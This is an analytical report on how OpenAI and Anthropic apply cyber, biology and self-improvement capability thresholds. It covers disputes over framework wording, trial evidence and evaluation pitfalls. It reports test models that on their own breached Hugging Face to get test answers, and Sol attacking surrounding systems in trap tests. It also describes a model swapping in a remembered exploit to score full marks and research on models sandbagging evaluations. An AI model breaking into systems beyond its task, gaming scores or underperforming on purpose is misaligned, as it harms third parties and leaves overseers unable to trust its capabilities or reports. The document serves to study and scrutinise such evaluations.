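The first public dispute over this wording concerned the High level. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch, for instance, a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group was in effect alleging that OpenAI had broken the law.

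*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were required only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me."

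The framework mostly supports the critics. It sets out each level in a table, where the phrase about autonomy is in the risk column and the safeguards column lists protection against misalignment without any such condition. It also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. That suggests OpenAI should have made the argument in a safeguards report, instead of treating it as a reason not to need the safeguards. In OpenAI's favour, the risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and some of them have little purpose if a model can't act by itself for long.

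OpenAI's reading also fits poorly with the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. One of the two ways to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and a model that did so would have long-range autonomy almost by definition. OpenAI's position makes sense only if GPT-5.3-Codex reached High the other way, by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, or if the company rated it High as a precaution.

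OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. On such evidence, OpenAI could say it hadn't observed long-range autonomy but could hardly rule it out.

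SB 53 allows penalties that could run into millions of dollars. The California Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had breached Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. In *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and promised a review under the Preparedness Framework.

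OpenAI had rated Sol as High. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several critics thought the breach showed at least one of the models was Critical. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criterion. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported this, since the models had worked independently over a weekend. But he wasn't sure that the exploits satisfied the wording "all severity levels", and thought the threshold might require more severe exploits that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI didn't answer questions about whether the models had met the criterion and said its review was still under way.

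Johnston's doubt applies only to the first condition. The second doesn't mention severity, and the framework's examples suggest that a previously unknown flaw is enough to make an attack novel. Nobody had given the models a plan for attacking Hugging Face, or even told them to attack it. The main remaining question is whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target. Reasonable judges could disagree, but the case for Critical was stronger than Johnston's concession suggests.

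OpenAI published its incident report on 26 August. The report's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the breach mainly to a research model meant only for internal use and calls the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI quarantined that model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked both groups to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. That period included the breach, but not the model's earlier training or OpenAI's discovery on 20 July that its own models were responsible.

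Six days after the report, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and called it the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI had therefore not given the designation to the research model that attacked a real company, an attack in which Astra took no part. OpenAI may have judged that the breach fell short of the criterion, or it may have seen no need to classify a model it had locked away. Critics had asked how the threshold applied to this case, the most relevant so far, and they still had no answer.

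### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. A model meets the criterion if it can do certain things, so OpenAI was acting on a weaker finding than the criterion requires. The framework encourages this, because it also calls for extreme caution with models that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical level.

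OpenAI then spent more than three weeks gathering evidence. It started with ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw, but no working exploit. Sixteen checks measure how far the model gets. The model scores 50% for a flaw if its five attempts together pass eight of the checks, and 100% if any attempt gets the target to run code of the model's choosing.

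Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. This showed that it could turn known flaws into working attacks. But the first condition concerns flaws that nobody has reported, so no ExploitBench score could have met it.

OpenAI also suspected contamination. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case where Astra failed to exploit the flaw in its task, then recalled a different old flaw and used that instead. The scoring rule still gave it full marks, which would be unfair to the other entrants in a contest. Recalling old flaws is somewhat relevant to a threshold test, because real attackers also use them against computers that nobody has updated, but it isn't evidence that Astra can find new ones.

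OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ends, so that Astra couldn't rely on remembered answers. Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). During the test it also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. This was direct evidence on the first condition, although the test didn't require finding new flaws. Both flaws were in the same piece of software, however, so they are little evidence that Astra could do this in "many" systems.

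A separate internal test, Sandbox Bench, covered more software. It had 22 challenges, and all but one involved flaws that weren't publicly known. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one.

The expert assessment came closest to the criterion. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, some standard tools, and the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core). The experts could supervise for safety and check the results but couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

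After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. Johnston had suggested that this kind of access might be needed.

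OpenAI also had the security company Irregular test Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through unknown flaws. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

### What OpenAI paused

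The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI took narrower measures, many of them before it declared Astra Critical.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. After 7 August, OpenAI also stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing its own model because of cyber concerns.

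OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, in which automated systems examine a model's reasoning and actions and page staff about likely violations of important security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company had already required monitoring for training and evaluations that used tools, and after 7 August it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra.

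OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August, then declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September. By then it had trained Astra to refuse more requests for attacks. In tests that tried to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

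These precautions were substantial and expensive, but the capability threshold was only part of the reason for them. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", yet in its September account it dates the two-week pause from that incident. Concern about Astra's capability level mainly led OpenAI to add stricter security and wider monitoring.

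OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls, so not all development stopped. A strict reader could say that this broke the rule to halt. OpenAI could answer that the rule applies only once a model has reached the level, and that it had specified the safeguards by 1 September. Acting during the weeks of uncertainty was much better than waiting for a formal finding. But the duty to halt never took full effect, because the finding that would have triggered it came after the largest training run had restarted. The framework sets no deadline for moving from "cannot rule out" to a decision.

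OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress, and OpenAI then released Astra under the old conditions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, so one model may have to be judged against two sets of wording.

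### Would two judges have agreed on Astra?

The table lists the strongest evidence for and against Astra on each disputed term.

| Term | Evidence that Astra met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "all severity levels" | full control of an operating system | the set of recent flaws contained only high-severity ones |
| "many" systems | unknown flaws in browsers, phones, databases and an operating system | OpenAI's experts tested only two products |
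| "hardened" | success against a browser's official release | no success on Irregular's "fully hardened" targets |
| "without human intervention" | experts gave no ideas or directions | experts noticed the missing defences and set a second task |
| "novel" | attacks used unknown flaws | a new flaw isn't necessarily a new strategy |

One judge could accept the evidence in the middle column and call Astra Critical, while another could insist on fully hardened targets and more than two products, and leave it at High. The criterion allows both readings. The referees at the 1991 Loebner contest similarly disagreed about which questions were still on topic.

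The first condition is especially open to disagreement because a model has to satisfy all of its terms at once. If two judges agreed about each of its four disputed terms 90% of the time, with each term independent of the others, they would agree about all four only 66% of the time. Some of their disagreements wouldn't change the verdict, but for a model near the threshold, many would.

OpenAI chose the more demanding verdict for itself, although Irregular's result would have given it a respectable reason not to. It also loosened the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This version leaves out severity and allows some human involvement that the original phrase, "without human intervention", might exclude. The new criterion is more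 workable, but under it the research model that breached Hugging Face also looks closer to Critical than it did under the wording critics were arguing about in July.

A model that could break into all of Irregular's targets would be Critical under almost any interpretation of the threshold. The vague terms matter most when the first models approach the threshold, because that is when a developer has the least experience applying it and the most reason to want extra time.

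### The threshold for AI self-improvement

Critics have found similar faults in the Critical level for AI self-improvement, which requires either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up in AI progress sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that the threshold comes too late, can't be measured and has no outside judge.

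According to the post, the framework describes the first indicator only as "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It provides no benchmark and doesn't specify how much of a scientist's work the agent must do better than people. The second indicator depends on what counts as one generation of improvement. The framework gives the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 as an example, but doesn't explain how to recognise an equally large step between later models. It also doesn't define "several months". If that means six, there would be thirty months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the rule took effect (the post puts it at roughly three years).

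According to the post, a fivefold speed-up might fall within the error of existing measurements. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly pretraining becomes more efficient, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of about three, so a lasting fivefold change should still be detectable on that measure. The post's objection is stronger for reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which have produced many recent gains but are harder to measure precisely.

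The complaint about outside judges was based on the GPT-5.5 system card, which listed external evaluators for biology, cyberattack and sandbagging but none for self-improvement. This has improved somewhat, since METR judged in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level. For Astra, OpenAI relied on its own five tests and concluded that the model didn't reach even the High level. In one test, Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments (78%), below the indicative threshold.

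Some features of this assessment could make the rating too low. In one test, a language model gives zero to any attempt it classes as cheating, and Astra can underperform undetected when told to. But OpenAI dropped an older test after finding that some of its problems were impossible under the test conditions, a fault that would have made its models look weaker than they were.

OpenAI came closest to replying in November, when it brought in four outside groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring. That scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent verdict on whether a model has reached the self-improvement threshold.

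As a replacement, the post proposes that developers halt once a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. One reader responded with reasons to stop immediately, and the reply was that people would accept a future limit more readily than one today. The post describes the exact figure as somewhat arbitrary and treats fixing a concrete limit in advance as more important.

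A numerical limit would end the argument over "superhuman", but applying it would still take judgement. The proposed limit of two months' full-time work is about 350 hours. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. The same test runs could put Sol at 3% of the limit or at more than three-quarters of it.

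## Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

OpenAI tested Astra on real software, but Anthropic has to use harmless substitutes, such as exam questions, written plans and ordinary laboratory work, to judge how much its models could help with biological weapons.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The lower one, CB-1, concerns weapons of a known kind with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

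The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has changed its wording at least twice. Anthropic added an early version in March 2025, which covered models that could substantially improve a moderately resourced state's weapons development. By February 2026 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the potential damage had to be far beyond that of COVID-19. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the model has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Its help has to enable a well-resourced team to go all the way from design to use without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise need.

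The July wording is easier to apply. It describes a well-resourced team as one that might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates, and it sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It also lowers the scale of harm to roughly that of COVID-19. But it probably requires a more capable model. A model that halved the time a specialist needed would be a significant help, but the team would still need the specialist. Such a model could meet the February threshold but not the July one.

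### Uplift and its comparison group

The lower threshold is about uplift, so a test needs a comparison group. If 30 of 100 novices complete a task with a model's help, the model may have done almost nothing or almost everything. It depends on whether 28 or only 3 of another 100 novices would have managed without it. Researchers often report the ratio of the two success rates:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{p_{\text{with model}}}{p_{\text{without model}}}$$

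The ratio is about 1.07 in the first case and 10 in the second. The ratio can also be misleading, because a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to ten in 10,000 is also a tenfold uplift.

A good trial needs dozens of people, a laboratory and several months, and a developer may release several models in that time. Developers therefore rely heavily on sets of expert questions, which a model can answer in hours. These questions test only whether the model knows what a good adviser would know. Using the results to predict that a novice with the model's help will succeed more often also assumes that the novice will ask the right things, recognise good advice and manage to follow it.

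Question sets are still useful for ruling out a danger, since a model that doesn't know the answers probably can't help a novice much. But once a model answers most of the questions correctly, they can't rule out the danger or show how much the model would help anyone.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first relied on tests that it specified in advance, but in October 2024 it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 let a model keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

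Claude Sonnet 3.7 had met that condition. For its successor, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without the model's help. Experts also probed the model for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 also covers long virology tasks, virology questions with images, questions about weapons, a general biology benchmark and a test of whether the model could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run.

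In the planning trials, people did 2.53 times as well with Opus 4 as without it. That's a large effect, but a written plan is only an early step towards making and using a weapon, which is what the criterion is about. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, and it released the model with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these are meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. In its announcement, Anthropic described the decision as erring on the side of caution and said that acting early gave it time to refine the protections before it needed them.

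The affirmative-case rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose the threshold is a threefold uplift, and a trial gives an estimate of 2.5 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 4. The true uplift could be above or below three, so the developer must add safeguards because it hasn't shown that the model is safe. If it had to act only when a model was shown to be dangerous, it could continue without them. The affirmative-case rule also removes a reason to run small trials, since a smaller trial gives a wider interval, which makes it harder to rule out uplift above the threshold.

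Anthropic could follow the rule fairly easily in this case because it had started preparing the safeguards before Opus 4 was finished. Without them, Anthropic could have had to hold the model back after the same finding.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap lasted from May 2025, the month of the Opus 4 decision, until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the risk was probably lower than that number suggests, but a cautious threshold decision reduces risk only for the requests that its safeguards cover.

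### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Better evidence on how much models help novices came nine months after the Opus 4 decision. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

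The participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

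Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table gives this result and two estimates from a statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks. The researchers chose that model after the trial, so its estimates are more tentative.

| Measure | Uplift ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
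| A typical task, combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

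So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a difference, and its main result therefore doesn't show that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If a threshold required a doubling of the success rate, this trial could not show whether the models had reached it. It could rule out a tripling by the usual statistical standard, though only for these novices and these tasks.

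The trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's planning result either. The 2.53 for Opus 4 lies just inside the interval for the core tasks, and a model may well help more with planning than with laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues took unusual care to limit who could influence the result. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, which would look suspicious in a developer's own test, but they did so before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. It could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

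### Good answers and failed experiments

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on expert question sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology. By then, leading models were beating experts on tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected the models to help novices, predicting success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

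The question sets therefore measured uplift poorly, at least for these novices. One reason is that the models often gave wrong details about molecular cloning, one of the core tasks, so people with AI ordered their first materials sooner but ordered the right ones about as often as people without it. Experts also tend to ask questions using technical terms that a novice wouldn't know, and they are more likely to notice a wrong answer.

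The rest of the gap may come from how people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach the technique better than reading about it. Heavier AI users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones, which is weak evidence that more practice with AI would not have helped. It is weak because people who were struggling may have asked for help more often.

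In this trial, the question sets made models look more dangerous than they were, which is the safer error for a threshold test. But the error may not stay that size. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Later models may give fewer wrong details, and novices may get better at using them. The trial can't determine whether the main obstacle was poor manual skill or bad advice. Better models would add little in the first case but could add a great deal in the second.

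Scores have kept rising since then. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear increase on several biology benchmarks over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family, but only because their safeguards block them from answering.

The trial also has little bearing on the higher threshold, which is about teams with scientific training. Anthropic's studies suggest that people with doctorates benefit more from the models. The studies showed little uplift for this group from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and meaningful uplift from Opus 4. With Opus 4.5, the group came close to a mark Anthropic had set in advance as critical.

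### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026, days after Hong and colleagues published their trial, Anthropic dropped the main promise in its policy, which was to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises ASL-3 safeguards or better at the lower biological threshold. At the higher one, it promises to extend those safeguards to more uses of the model, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers. It now recommends protection against well-resourced attackers who try to steal the model or get round its safeguards, but doesn't commit to providing that protection unless others do.

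Anthropic said that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models could pass the biology tests that were easy to run, but the evidence was too weak to convince the public that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of capability-threshold policies in 2023 and later worked on Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy, gave Opus 4 as an example. More than nine months after adding safeguards to that model, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

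This makes a "cannot rule out" rule much more burdensome at the higher threshold. A developer can tolerate ambiguity for years if the rule only requires classifiers it already has. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach the higher threshold within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve the protection the old policy implied for that threshold in the time available unless it stopped developing models, perhaps for years, or released them only in very limited ways.

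Karnofsky argued that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and encourage less careful competitors. He also thought the old rules were damaging Anthropic's judgement about risk, because staff have a strong reason to argue that a model is under the threshold if admitting it is over means stopping work. He expected a risk report with no automatic consequences to be more honest. He credited the old policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, and thought that goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable.

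Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. People had relied on that understanding, some when choosing where to work. Critics also objected that a company isn't bound by a rule it can rewrite when the rule starts to hurt the company. Others feared that if no developer had to show its risk was low before a release, the whole industry would stop trying.

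Karnofsky replied that a pause by one company had never been a main goal, and that the early proposals included escape clauses for a developer whose competitors raced ahead. They did, but a developer that used the clause had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic didn't declare this when it changed its policy, because it didn't think its models posed a high risk. Karnofsky considered waiting until the clause was needed and said this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He preferred to act early because the old commitments were already distorting the company's safety work.

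His argument about honesty is persuasive, and METR's later criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that the new reports at least give outsiders something to examine. But his argument also supports the critics' suspicion that the old rule would have failed as soon as it became burdensome. Measurement was difficult, but Anthropic also failed to keep a promise that didn't require knowing how dangerous any model was. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards in writing by the time it had an ASL-3 model, and it had still not published a definition when it released Opus 4.

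### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The general public gets the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with strong biology and cyber safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher biological threshold.

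It had said the same of earlier Mythos models. In an April trial of Mythos Preview, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that assessment, adds that the model tended to over-engineer designs and couldn't reliably distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave experts 16 hours to complete one of two exercises with the model, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews developers' system cards, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without it. But no report so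 far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but often cited work that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders credited the model with saving about 13 days. But these figures come from opinions about what would have happened without the model, since no second group did the exercise without it. Such opinions can be badly wrong. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did.

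The low feasibility scores are stronger evidence for Anthropic's judgement, because a team that saves 13 days on a plan that won't work is no closer to a weapon. The scores may still understate the model's abilities, since a real weapons programme would have months to discard bad ideas and try again. Participants also reported significant problems with the software around the model, which Anthropic didn't necessarily attribute to the model.

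Mowshowitz agreed with the decision. He thought the results were a modest improvement on those of earlier models and that the new model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. But he objected to the method, in which Anthropic gathers a great deal of data, sees that the numbers have gone up and then decides whether they have gone up enough. He asked Anthropic to say what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

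He also doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in advance, and he expects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' characteristic failures. If the reports are limited mainly by poor judgement about which plans would work, feasibility scores could stay near 3 for several generations of models, then rise sharply with no warning from the earlier scores when a new model, or a better way of using an old one, supplies that judgement. Anthropic has some protection against such a jump because it released Mythos 5 in June with added safeguards aimed at both thresholds, although it judged that the model had reached only the lower one.

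## When a low score is the convenient result

Few contests give an entrant a reason to score low, but low scores from Mythos 5.2 suited Anthropic. The company relied heavily on them to argue that the model was below Anthropic's higher biological threshold.

Unlike most competitors, a golfer can gain by playing badly. A golfer's handicap, the number of strokes the rules let them deduct, depends on past scores, so bad rounds now can make it easier to win next month. Golfers call playing badly on purpose for this reason sandbagging. The handicap system partly guards against it by using only the best eight of a player's last twenty rounds.

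A developer whose model is near a capability threshold has an incentive to get a low score. It could report the lowest of several runs, but it may not need to. Weak elicitation lowers a score even when nobody intends it to, and the model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Apart from contamination and cheating, most of what goes wrong in a test lowers the score, so a score is usually a lower bound on ability. The gap can be large. A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test, and better software around GPT-6 Astra raised its First Proof result from seven problems to nine. The most systematic evidence is on computing time, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports 80% time horizons for cyberattack tasks, meaning the length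 of task that a model completes four times out of five. The best models' horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

A small token budget understates a model's ability most on long tasks, because the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would need. According to AISI, an hour-long task takes a model millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester with a 2.5-million-token limit would have concluded that no model could finish it.

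In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench kept rising well past the usual budgets. Newer models generally made better use of the extra tokens, as AISI and the security company Irregular had also found in cyber tests. A tester who keeps the same budget may therefore underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

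The researchers also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, which raised scores on every benchmark where they studied the effect. The ImageNet organisers barred Baidu for something similar, but repeated tries are realistic in a threshold test because an attacker can also try again. In some runs, including all the cyber ones, the model learned whether each answer was right. That's fair for cyberattacks, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but it would be too generous for biology, where finding out may take weeks in a laboratory.

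*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that extra computing brings diminishing returns and eventually a plateau for models from every period it examined. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model in AISI's study levelled off within the usual budget. A tester can therefore raise the budget until the score stops rising, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit can produce a false plateau. This can take a lot of computing. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, at up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 18 billion tokens for a single model.

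### Refusals that look like failures

Safety training can also lower a score. One of the biology tests that OpenAI ran on Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people mostly learn in a laboratory. The test's indicative threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused or only partly answered about 16 of the questions.

OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio excludes refused questions when it scores its own tests, and that method would give about 86%. Either correction puts Astra above the mark. There was a reasonable case for each of METR's three options for scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Here, though, counting refusals as failures is a mistake, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it for someone who gets around its safeguards.

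For the tests tied to its Critical level in biology, OpenAI also used a version of Astra that it had trained not to refuse. Scores can still be misleadingly low for other reasons. In one test, which OpenAI has since retired, the task was to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Both versions of Astra scored 0%, while the older Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random should be right about 20% of the time. OpenAI hadn't told the models that exactly one candidate was right, so Astra may have been naming several or none. Whatever the reason, a score that far below chance is weak evidence about Astra's knowledge of proteins, yet it was well under the 30% indicative threshold.

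### Models that underperform on purpose

The term *sandbagging* became common in AI testing largely through a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) credits with formalising the idea for capability tests. Researchers soon showed that models could lower their performance to resemble a weaker system. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models first took a general knowledge test normally and were then told to aim for a particular score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform, so the problem probably grows as models improve.

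In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), AISI and its collaborators tested whether evaluators could detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging the three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

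More encouragingly, training an underperforming model in the exercise on a single correct worked example from the test restored its full performance. This was a poor way to detect deliberate underperformance, because the same training sometimes improved honest models. But evaluators don't need to know why a model scored badly to apply a threshold. If one example raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already, and the higher score is the one to compare with the threshold.

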